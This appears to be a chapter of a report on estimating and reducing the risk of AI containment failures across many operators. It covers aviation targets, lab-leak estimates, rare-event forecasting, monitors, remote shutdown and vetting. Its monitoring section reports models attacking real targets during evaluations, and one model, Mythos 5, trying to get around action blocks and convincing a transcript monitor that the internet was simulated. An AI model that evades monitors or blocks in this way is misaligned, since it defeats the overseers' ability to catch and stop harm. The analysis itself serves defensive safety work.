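The strongest guarantee is that no failure will ever happen. Testing can't establish this, because a system with a small failure rate could still pass every test. The guarantee requires an argument that failure is impossible, for example because the model runs on a computer with no network connection.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They find that each field sets absolute requirements for the events it considers unacceptable and estimates probabilities for the rest. They want AI developers to do the same, but think strong absolute guarantees are not possible while nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its decisions. This lack of understanding limits guarantees about the model more than guarantees about its barriers.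 An engineer can confirm that a cable is unplugged without understanding the model, but someone may later reconnect it.

A second promise limits the expected number of failures. This is the easiest to calculate, but it doesn't distinguish one failure every year from 10,000 failures at once every 10,000 years.

A third approach is to limit how much harm a failure can do. An operator can give its agent access to only 1,000 customer records, or a payment card with a $10,000 limit, without knowing how often the agent will misbehave. But these caps add up across a fleet. If 10,000 operators each cap their losses at $100,000, a flaw that affects all of them could still cost $1 billion. A cap also covers only the harm the operator thought of, so an agent with a spending limit can still break into another company's database.

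The last promise limits the time until someone detects a failure and recovers from it. The average number of undetected failures at any moment equals the number of failures per year times the average number of years each goes undetected. If a fleet has ten failures a year and each goes unnoticed for seven months, as one of Anthropic's did, about six are undetected at any time. If operators notice each one within an hour, the fleet has an undetected failure only about 0.1% of the time. Fast detection helps most when harm builds up slowly, and does little for a patient whose medical records leaked in the first minute.

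### How aviation sets a target for each part

Aviation regulators have already worked out how to turn a target for the whole system into one for each part. Under rule 25.1309 of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA, any failure in a large aircraft's systems that would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must be "extremely improbable". The regulators' guidance takes this to mean no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

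It starts from the historical record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. About 10% of these accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours, and the regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could each be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

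1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

EASA acknowledges in its guidance that the number 100 is arbitrary. Without such a number, engineers would have to analyse every system on the aircraft before they could tell whether any one of them was safe enough.

The regulators allow less severe failures to happen more often. The limit is 1 in 10 million per flight hour for a "hazardous" failure, such as one that seriously injures a few people, and 1 in 100,000 for a "major" one. They also require that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is.

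This system limits the expected number of accidents but does not rule them out. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year in aircraft that only just met the overall limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour, they would average five accidents a year from system failures.

An AI regulator could follow the same steps. Suppose it will accept one containment failure with irreversible harm per century among 10,000 operators, or 1 in a million per operator-year. If this could happen in ten ways, such as through prompt injection or a bribed administrator, the regulator could allow each one a probability of 1 in 10 million per operator-year.

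The operators don't all need the same limit. If 9,900 of them can achieve a failure rate of 1 in 10 million, they use only a tenth of the allowance, and the other 100 can each have a rate of about 1 in 11,000. This might suit a fleet in which a few operators do most of the dangerous work. Unlike a limit per flight hour, a limit on the whole fleet requires each operator to become safer as the fleet grows.

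Aviation has three advantages that AI lacks. Regulators approve each design before it carries passengers, aircraft of the same type are nearly identical, and airlines record their flight hours. The derivation also starts from a historical accident rate, which nobody has for AI operators.

### Why two estimates of laboratory escapes differ 2,000-fold

The closest precedent for estimating a containment rate without good records is a dispute about laboratories that study dangerous viruses. It followed the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier's announcement in 2011 that his laboratory had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread among mammals.

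Klotz and Sylvester's estimate of 0.2% per laboratory per year came from four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015), Fouchier used the same US records to estimate that his own laboratory would have fewer than one infection in a million years.

The two calculations counted different things. Klotz and Sylvester counted infections with any organism in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, and divided by the number of registered laboratories at all levels. Fouchier counted only viral infections and, because there were none, put the number at less than one. He divided this by 70,000 person-years, based on about 10,000 people having access to the laboratories each year, and multiplied by the ten people with access to his own laboratory. He then reduced the result to account for his laboratory's extra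 precautions.

| Difference in Fouchier's calculation | Lowers the rate by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one infection instead of four | 4 | US records |
| Ten people with access instead of the average 34 | 3.4 | US records |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Studies of early treatment |

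Multiplied together, these factors come to about 2,000. The first two, which concern only what to count, contribute a factor of 14, and the precautions contribute a factor of 143.

*Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) challenged nearly every row. Observing no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to three in that many laboratory-years, or 0.15%, barely lower than Klotz and Sylvester's figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten arbitrary. They also argued that the adjustments for vaccines and drugs partly count the same benefit twice, because many workers in the original records already had such protection.

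They also objected to counting everyone with access, since some of those people rarely enter the laboratory. Laboratories at one US government institute had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about a 1% chance of infection per person in 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. This is about 100,000 times Fouchier's figure for each member of his staff, though it comes from ordinary laboratories and is based on only three infections.

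Precautions in one laboratory may also be irrelevant to an accident in another. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent out dangerous material because they thought it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. The people at risk were in the laboratories that received it.

Fouchier then estimated the chance that an infected worker would infect others, and assumed that quarantine would cut it by a factor of 100. With the factor of five for antiviral drugs, the combined reduction is a factor of 500, but both measures work only if somebody notices the exposure. Klotz and Sylvester cite a simulation in which an escape had a 5–15% chance of never being detected. If that share of exposures went unnoticed, the combined reduction would be a factor of between 7 and 19 instead of 500. An AI operator would make the same mistake if it multiplied the benefits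 of two safeguards that depend on the same alarm.

Fouchier accepted some of these criticisms. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), he agreed that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed further analysis, that vaccines are not readily available for some strains, and that biosafety measures can't stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

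In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, Klotz assumed that 30 laboratories did such work for ten years, which gives a 45% chance of an escape at the higher rate and 0.03% at Fouchier's. Fouchier thought 30 was too many and put the number at just over a handful. With six laboratories, the chances would be 11% and 0.006%, so the number of laboratories matters far less than the rate.

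Fouchier's laboratory was probably safer than average, but the evidence can't show that it was 2,000 times safer. Much of his argument also concerned equipment, while most accidents involve human error. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, attributes 67% of incidents in one set of US reports and 79% in another to human error. In eight of the 11 laboratory infections he examined, nobody knew how the worker had caught the disease.

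Even if Fouchier was right about his own laboratory, his figure could support a guarantee for all 30 only if the others were just as safe. If one of them had the ordinary rate of 0.2%, the chance of an escape over ten years would rise from 0.03% to 2%.

### What a clean record can prove

The limit of three that Lipsitch and Inglesby used comes from a general result called the *rule of three*. As in the fleet formula, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is about e^(−np). The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the one for which e^(−np) = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so

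p < 3/n, with 95% confidence

To show that operators have a failure rate below 1 in a million per year, we would therefore need 3 million operator-years without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 operators would take 300 years to produce them. If one failure occurred in that time, we would need about 4.7 million operator-years in total.

The calculation assumes that operators notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the true limit is 30/n and the fleet needs 3,000 years. Failures can go unnoticed for years even in a closely regulated field. Klotz describes a US Defense Department laboratory that sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years, believing that it had killed the bacteria. For most of that time, its records would have shown no failures.

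A clean record is also weak evidence that failures with a shared cause are rare. If all 10,000 operators use the same model, one year of operation gives 10,000 chances to see an independent failure but only one chance to see a failure that affects every operator. After ten clean years, we could say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of such an event is below 26%. Even that bound would hold only if the software stayed much the same for all ten years, and companies replace large parts of theirs every few months.

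Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and watches it run for a time t without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running for another t without failing. By the same reasoning, a fleet that has run for one year without a failure has a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. An observer who ends up much more confident than this must have started with good reasons for confidence, such as knowledge of the design.

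Aviation has the same difficulty. Demonstrating a rate of 1 failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous running on 10,000 test machines. Butler and Finelli concluded in a paper for NASA that testing cannot establish such low rates for software. Aviation regulators instead accept calculations for hardware, whose parts have known failure rates, and control design errors, including those in software, by requiring a disciplined development process. A model's tendency to cross an open barrier is more like a design error than a worn part, so aviation offers no ready-made way to quantify it.

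### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Researchers have tried to overcome the limits of testing by getting more information from each test. A single answer shows only whether the model responded harmfully that time, and a question that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts.

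The forecasts by Jones and colleagues, described earlier, rely on a pattern in this hidden probability. Among the most dangerous queries, its negative logarithm tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

The first two rows of the hypothetical example below come from a test of 1,000 queries. Between them, the negative natural logarithm falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, so the forecast reduces it by another third at each further step.

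| Most dangerous query in | Chance that it produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Results from a test with no dangerous queries can be used to predict that a larger deployment will contain some. Jones and colleagues forecast how dangerous the worst misuse query would be, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

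Other methods make failures more common, then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. This method can estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. It measures error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% to within about 1% of their value. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million to 100 million samples to be as precise.

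*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts produce an unusually long answer, 10% of those produce a much longer one, and so on for four stages, the most extreme answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

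Extrapolation can fail in several ways. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but they did not study users who change their questions over time or attackers who adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change a question's risk by several orders of magnitude. The altered-model method has its own weakness, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If the altered model seldom produces one type of failure that the original can produce, the estimate may leave out most of the risk from that type.

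The mix of users can matter more than anything else. *SCARCE* (2026) examines how often a model will break its safety policy if a given share of users are hostile. Suppose ordinary users trigger a violation once in 10 million turns, and hostile users once in 100. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, the overall rate is about 1 in 100,000, and hostile users cause 99% of the violations. A test based only on ordinary conversations would underestimate the rate 100-fold.

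A model might also behave well only during tests. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains that a model that hid its intentions might make so few mistakes that testers never caught it. The centre hopes to estimate the danger from a model's internal structure instead. For example, a catastrophe might require 20 internal features to be active together, each with a probability of 1 in 100. If the features were independent, the chance would be 1 in 10^40, but if one unusual input activated all 20, it could be as high as 1 in 100. In the centre's experiments, this approach had not yet done better than methods like Angell and colleagues'.

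The most realistic forecasts come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Researchers took the openings of recent real conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. After release, they checked the forecast against real traffic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a type of error would become more or less common. The simulated conversations also made models much less likely to suspect a test.

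This is good evidence about fairly common misbehaviour in chat. However, Eshra and colleagues point out that the method loses precision when events are very rare. It is also harder to apply to agents, because a simulation has to imitate the outside systems they use. Both limitations apply to containment failures, which are rare and mostly involve agents. At best, these methods can estimate how often a model crosses an open barrier, but not how many operators have left one open.

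### What a credible argument would contain

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case doesn't replace a risk model, because it need not cover every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases. A safety case for a fleet would need at least four kinds of evidence.

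A guarantee for the whole fleet would have to start with a count of operators, since a rate per operator limits the total only if we know how many operators there are. Operators missing from the count may also be the weakest. If a regulator overlooked 500 operators, each with an annual failure rate of 1 in 100, those operators would add five expected failures a year, more than four times the fleet's total in the earlier example with 100 weak operators.

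The second requirement is a limit on how bad the worst operators can be, which random inspections can't provide. Suppose an auditor inspects 300 of 10,000 operators at random and finds that all of them have strong containment. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the fleet is weak, but that still allows almost 100 weak operators. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, they would cause about one failure a year, and if each were certain to fail, they would cause about 100. If only ten operators were weak, the auditor would have to inspect about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The guarantee therefore requires either inspecting every operator or a barrier that every operator is known to have.

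A guarantee for the whole fleet would also need evidence about shared causes of failure. A long record without containment failures provides almost none, so the evidence has to come from the structure of the fleet, such as which models, agent software and cloud services each operator uses. A regulator could then ask how many operators one faulty update would reach and how quickly they could undo it. Drills could measure the time needed to undo it directly.

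Finally, the argument needs incident reports that state how many runs or operator-years they cover. A useful report would also state how serious each failure was, how long it went unnoticed, and which supplier's products were involved. It would describe how the operator searched for failures, because otherwise the operators that search hardest will look the most dangerous. Reports of no failures matter just as much, because nobody can calculate a rate without them.

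### What the new reporting laws collect

Two US state laws will require some of the incident reporting that a fleet-wide guarantee would need. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report.

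| Evidence a fleet needs | What the two laws provide |
|---|---|
| Count of operators | None, because the duties fall on developers |
| Limit on the worst operator | None |
| Shared causes | Some, if a reported incident reveals a fault in a widely used model |
| Incidents with denominators | Serious incidents only, with no number of runs |

An SB 53 report must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer can provide all this without revealing how many times the model ran. An incident generally qualifies only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Most of the failures that AI companies disclosed in 2026 hurt nobody, so they probably would not have qualified.

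These choices make sense for laws meant to alert officials to emergencies, because officials could miss an urgent case among thousands of minor ones. A separate yearly return could collect the minor failures and the number of runs, which are needed to calculate a failure rate, without requiring anyone to respond within days. Extending it to every operator would be much harder, because many small businesses would have to count things they don't record now.

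### Whether such numbers are worth using

Some risk experts doubt that anyone should calculate numbers like these. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* describes a 1,021-page analysis that the US government commissioned from the company Gryphon Scientific during the laboratory dispute. The analysis estimated that US influenza and coronavirus laboratories would have one accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, with about a 1 in 250 chance that it would start a pandemic, which works out to one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. Yet Rocco Casagrande, who co-wrote the report, told Undark that it explains why estimating the absolute risk is a bad idea. There was too little data on human error, and nobody could estimate the chance of a deliberate release.

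Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who advised on the process, called the report conscientious but so long and complex that it was "essentially unauditable". He also said that companies and regulators feel pressure to produce a specific number and can usually find a contractor to supply one. A year after the report came out, the government resumed funding for the research under new oversight procedures. Daniel Rozell, who studies risk analysis, wondered whether the exercise had only served to justify a decision already made.

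The case for using numbers is that people who refuse to calculate still make assumptions, which are harder to see. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI risks be estimated only to the nearest order of magnitude, with the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate written down. This addresses much of Fischhoff's complaint, provided the document is short enough to read.

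The laboratory dispute supports this view better than it supports either side's estimate. Fouchier published his calculation rather than saying only that his laboratory was very safe, so his critics could find the factor of ten instead of merely disagreeing, and he agreed that it needed more work. Numbers can also be useful for comparisons when the absolute values are doubtful. Casagrande thought the Gryphon report had helped show which kinds of experiment were riskier.

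How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. If a regulator wanted less than a 1% chance of an escape from 30 laboratories over ten years, Fouchier's rate would pass easily and Klotz's would fail badly, so the calculation alone could not justify approval. The same is true of an AI fleet whose plausible failure rates fall on both sides of the limit. But a regulator can reject a bad argument without knowing the true rate. If an operator claims a failure rate of 1 in a million a year, the regulator can ask what evidence the operator has in place of 3 million years of operation without a failure.

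## How far central controls can reduce the risk

A *central control* is a safeguard that a developer, host, software supplier or regulator applies to many operators at once. Training each operator's staff achieves little, as the phishing trials showed, and the weakest operators often have the least reason to improve. When a supplier changes a setting for all its customers, the change doesn't depend on their skill or attention.

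### What each control can stop

| Control | Who applies it | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default settings | Software supplier | Barriers left open because nobody changed a setting | Operators who switch the setting off |
| Compulsory strong authentication | Host or software supplier | Logins with a stolen or guessed password | Misuse by a person or agent who has already logged in |
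| Automatic updates | Software supplier | Attacks through flaws that have a fix | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Monitoring and blocking | The model's host | Harmful actions that the monitor recognises | Actions that look legitimate |
| Remote shutdown | The model's host | A failure still in progress | Harm already done |
| Vetting of operators | Developer, host or regulator | Weak operators obtaining a risky model | Operators who get a model elsewhere |

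The first three mostly reduce the chance that a barrier is open. Monitoring and shutdown raise the chance of stopping a model in time, and vetting changes which operators are in the fleet.

Some controls depend on others. Requiring operators to set a new administrator key before LiteLLM starts would have prevented the mistake behind all 294 open gateways that Wiz found. But a safer default in a new release protects only the operators who install that release, and the typical exposed n8n server was about four months behind. Automatic updates would deliver the new default to operators who never check for new releases.

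### Why coverage has to follow the risk

Let c be a control's *coverage*, the share of operators it reaches, and let e be its effectiveness, the share of failures it prevents among them. If all operators have the same failure rate, the covered ones keep a fraction 1 − e of their risk and the others keep all of theirs:

remaining risk = c(1 − e) + (1 − c) = 1 − ce

With 99.5% coverage and 99% effectiveness, about 1.5% of the risk would remain.

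The result is very different for the hypothetical fleet of 9,900 strong operators, with a yearly failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and 100 weak ones, with a rate of 1 in 100. If the control reaches everyone except 50 of the weak operators, expected failures fall from 1.1 a year to 0.51, because the 50 operators it misses still cause 0.5 a year. Coverage is again 99.5%, so the formula gives a much lower figure of 0.016 a year.

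| Weak operators out of reach | Coverage | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.51 | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.0 | 63% |

The formula works for unequal operators if c is the share of expected failures that comes from covered operators, rather than the share of operators covered. In the example with 50 weak operators out of reach, that share is only 54.5%. A control that reached every operator but prevented only 54% of their failures would do just as well.

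Adding more controls doesn't help if they all miss the same operators. Ten more controls with the same gap would still leave 0.5 expected failures a year. Controls could easily share a gap, because an operator that runs abandoned software is likely to miss updates, new defaults and new login rules.

### What compulsory authentication achieved

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts at the company over five months in 2022. They estimate that attackers broke into 1.0071% of accounts without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.2%.

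The estimate depends on how many break-ins went undetected. Specialists confirmed 15,195 break-ins at accounts without the second factor and 1,525 at accounts with it. From random samples, Meyer and colleagues then estimated totals 466 times the first number and 39 times the second. If the specialists had found the same share of break-ins in both groups, the reduction would be about 91%.

The study was also not an experiment, and organisations that use a second factor may be more careful in other ways. A separate test by Meyer and colleagues avoids much of this problem by looking only at accounts with a second factor where attackers already had the password and tried to use it. Across 7,861 such accounts, the second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. It failed 1.7% of the time when the code came by text message and about 1% with Microsoft's own app.

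Login challenges are less effective against determined attackers. A Google study of consumer accounts, cited by Meyer and colleagues, found that they stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks.

Few organisations adopted this protection while it was optional. Microsoft's first *Cyber Signals* report found that 22% of identities in its business login system used strong authentication, according to VentureBeat. Microsoft had begun switching on a package called security defaults for new customers in October 2019. SC Media reports that more than 30 million organisations came to use it and had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's business customers overall. In *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, Weinert (2022) announced that Microsoft was extending the package to existing customers.

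Most customers keep security defaults that their provider switches on. Microsoft did this for 20 million customers on free plans, and 94% kept the defaults. But when it extended them to existing customers, it skipped those that had set up their own access rules and those that still used old login software. Customers with their own rules are probably safer than average, but those with old login software are probably less safe, so their share of the risk may be much larger than their share of the customer base.

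The 80% figure may partly reflect differences between new and old customers, but a comparison over time gives a similar result. Microsoft reports that the compromise rate of its consumer accounts fell to a sixth of its 2014 level by 2019, and credits the drop to challenging users whose logins looked risky. Other things also changed over that period, but both figures suggest that a central control can prevent roughly four in five break-ins across a large, mixed population.

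Snowflake, which stores companies' data in the cloud, made a similar change after attacks on its customers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in 2024 attackers hit more than 100 customer environments that did not have multi-factor authentication. Snowflake first let customers' administrators enforce it, then required it for people using accounts created from October 2024. In 2025 Snowflake extended the requirement to everyone who signs in to its main web interface with a password.

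The requirement did not apply to people who sign in through their employer's login system, to older accounts that software uses, or to trial accounts. Snowflake declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used multi-factor authentication. Without that number, and counts of break-ins before and after the requirement took effect, outsiders can't calculate how much it helped.

The exception for software matters most for AI agents, which can't read a code from a phone. For programs that don't support the second factor, Snowflake offers access tokens to replace passwords. An attacker who hijacks an agent can do whatever its token allows, however securely human users log in. Authentication also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its limits on its own. If stolen passwords caused 30% of containment failures, even perfect authentication could prevent only that 30%.

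### Whether monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents

The host can monitor for both hijacked agents and models that misbehave on their own. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on transcripts of the three incidents it disclosed in July.

Anthropic uses classifiers to block hacking in its released models. They were off during the tests but would have stopped all three sessions almost immediately. They flagged each transcript within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic gave them only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, and one flag is enough to end a session. They would be less useful against an agent that deletes a database while tidying up, because that doesn't look like hacking.

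Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs, had mixed results. If it denies three actions in a row, it asks the user whether to continue. If every action had the same independent chance d of denial, this would take an average of (1 − d³)/(d³(1 − d)) actions, which is the estimate in the last column of the table.

| Incident | Actions denied | Average number of actions before three denials in a row |
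|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | 7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | 11 |
| Internal research model | 7% | About 3,100 |

Real denials probably come in clusters, so the warning would appear sooner than this. Still, auto mode would have been a weak defence against the internal research model, possibly because its attack looked like an ordinary exercise. A user would also have made the final decision, and might have approved the attack out of habit.

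Blocking an action doesn't always end an attack. When Anthropic restarted the models from the point where auto mode had blocked them, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking its real target, but Mythos 5 often tried to get around the block. Its attempts were fairly simple and auto mode often caught them too, although Anthropic ran too few tests to say how often they would succeed.

Most worryingly, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated argument that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

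Without the reasoning, the same monitor would have missed the internal research model, whose actions alone raised no alarm. It caught that model only because the model wrote about the harm it was causing. A host could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, which would have caught all three incidents, but this would cost more and produce more false alarms.

In testing, Anthropic's newest monitors, which block sandbox escapes as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so the test is stronger evidence that they would catch a repeat than that they would catch a new kind of failure.

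Anthropic's controls also had gaps in coverage. Before July, it monitored much of its internal use of agents, but it admits that it had overlooked evaluations in its security work, especially those run by outside companies. All four of its incidents happened during evaluations.

OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that such costs make it harder for new companies to build leading models. The expense could also lead poorer developers to monitor less, which would leave another gap.

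### What a remote shutdown can do

Once a monitor raises an alarm, somebody has to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. Most of the delay, which OpenAI is trying to shorten, comes from waiting for stored permissions to expire.

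If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job ends automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞.

A 35-second central halt is fast, but an agent with a one-gigabit connection could send out more than 4 gigabytes in that time. Detection usually takes much longer than the halt. AISI took three days to notice its agents' behaviour and its staff took at most an hour to stop the runs, so a 35-second halt would have shortened that incident by no more than an hour. A halt also can't recall a stolen file or remove a malicious package from other people's computers.

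Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring and intervening while agents run cannot change the chance that an irreversible event eventually happens, assuming that review can't intercept the irreversible action. This assumption fits a monitor that reads transcripts the next day, but a classifier that checks a command before it runs may be able to intercept the action. The result is therefore a good reason to prefer blocking to later review, and to remove dangerous permissions where possible.

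OpenAI's 35-second halt covers its most advanced research jobs, and a separate system handles its public services. For long-running agents, OpenAI has a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can then let it continue. This leaves the decision with the user, who knows the task better than OpenAI does but may have poor judgement.

A host could cut off a single customer's account without consulting the customer, but it would first have to know which customer's agent was causing the harm. If it could identify only the model, it would have to either let one failure continue or interrupt thousands of operators.

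### Vetting operators before they get access

A host can also refuse to supply operators whose containment is poor. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The test environment should normally connect only to the model, and the organisation should check this before every evaluation. It should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the task has a solution, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model acts outside its scope.

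These conditions address most of the known causes of the incidents, but Anthropic applies them to a small group of specialists. Customers who use its models with the usual safeguards don't have to meet these conditions.

Vetting thousands of ordinary businesses would be harder because most of them are strong. Suppose an inspection identifies 80% of weak operators and wrongly fails 5% of strong ones. In the two-group fleet, it would reject 80 weak operators and 495 strong ones, so 86% of the rejected operators would be strong. A second, more thorough inspection of those 575 could correct many of the mistakes and would cost much less than inspecting all 10,000 thoroughly.

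The benefit depends on what rejected operators do next. If the 80 weak operators fix their problems or stop using AI agents, expected failures fall from 1.1 to about 0.3 a year. If half of them switch to a supplier that doesn't screen customers and keep the same failure rate, expected failures fall only to about 0.7.

### When the control itself fails everywhere

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that ran its protective software, crashing an estimated 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Software that customers had installed to make their systems safer caused the same fault on all the affected machines at the same time.

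AI hosts have had smaller failures of this kind. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services became slow or unavailable for over four hours after the company installed new monitoring software across its systems.

In both cases the systems stopped working instead of letting a model out, so neither was a containment failure. A designer can often choose which way a control fails. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests for output. This is the safer choice for research jobs, but a hospital that relied on an agent might be worse off if the agent stopped without warning.

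If a control stops working and the operators relying on it keep running, they return to their original failure rates until someone repairs it. A week-long outage would lose about 2% of the year's benefit. The greater danger is a fault in the control that itself causes failures, such as an update that opens a barrier at every operator or gives an attacker control of them all.

In the coverage example, the control prevents 0.59 failures a year and reaches 9,950 operators. If such a fault has a yearly chance q and causes failures at a fraction f of these operators, it adds q × f × 9,950 expected failures a year. The control reduces the expected total only if this is less than 0.59.

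| Covered operators that fail when the control does | The fault must be rarer than once in |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17,000 years |
| 10% | 1,700 years |
| 1% | 170 years |
| 0.1% | 17 years |

The answer changes if only the first failure matters. If the fault struck all 9,950 operators once in 1,000 years, the control would raise expected failures from 1.1 to 10.5 a year but lower the chance of at least one failure in a year from 67% to 40%. The chance would fall because a shared cause concentrates failures in fewer years.

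### How staged rollout limits the damage

A supplier can reduce the danger by sending an update to a few operators first and waiting to see what happens. Suppose it goes to 1% of operators, then to 10%, then to everyone, and the supplier has a chance d of noticing a fault during each of the two pauses. The average share of operators that receive a faulty update is

1% + (1 − d) × 9% + (1 − d)² × 90%

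| Chance of noticing the fault at each pause | Average share of operators affected |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 90% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 1.1% |

CrowdStrike's fault would have been easy to notice in a staged rollout because the computers crashed at once. A faulty monitor that lets harmful actions through might cause no visible trouble for months, so a pause of a day or two between stages would not reveal the fault. The supplier would have to send the monitor simulated harmful actions at each stage to check that it still blocked them. The first group should also include operators with old or unusual systems, because an update that works on well-kept machines may fail on theirs.

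Waiting leaves most operators exposed to the flaw the update fixes. With one-day pauses between groups, the average operator would wait about 1.9 days, and attackers could study the fix as soon as the first group received it. For an urgent fix, the supplier could shorten the pauses to an hour and accept a higher risk of missing a fault in the update.

Restarting systems needs the same care. In another incident, a protective mechanism paused some of OpenAI's scheduling while automated systems kept queuing changes. When the pause ended, all the changes took effect at once and put several of the systems that run OpenAI's models out of service. A host could cause a similar rush if it let thousands of agents resume together after an emergency shutdown.

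### What travels with published weights

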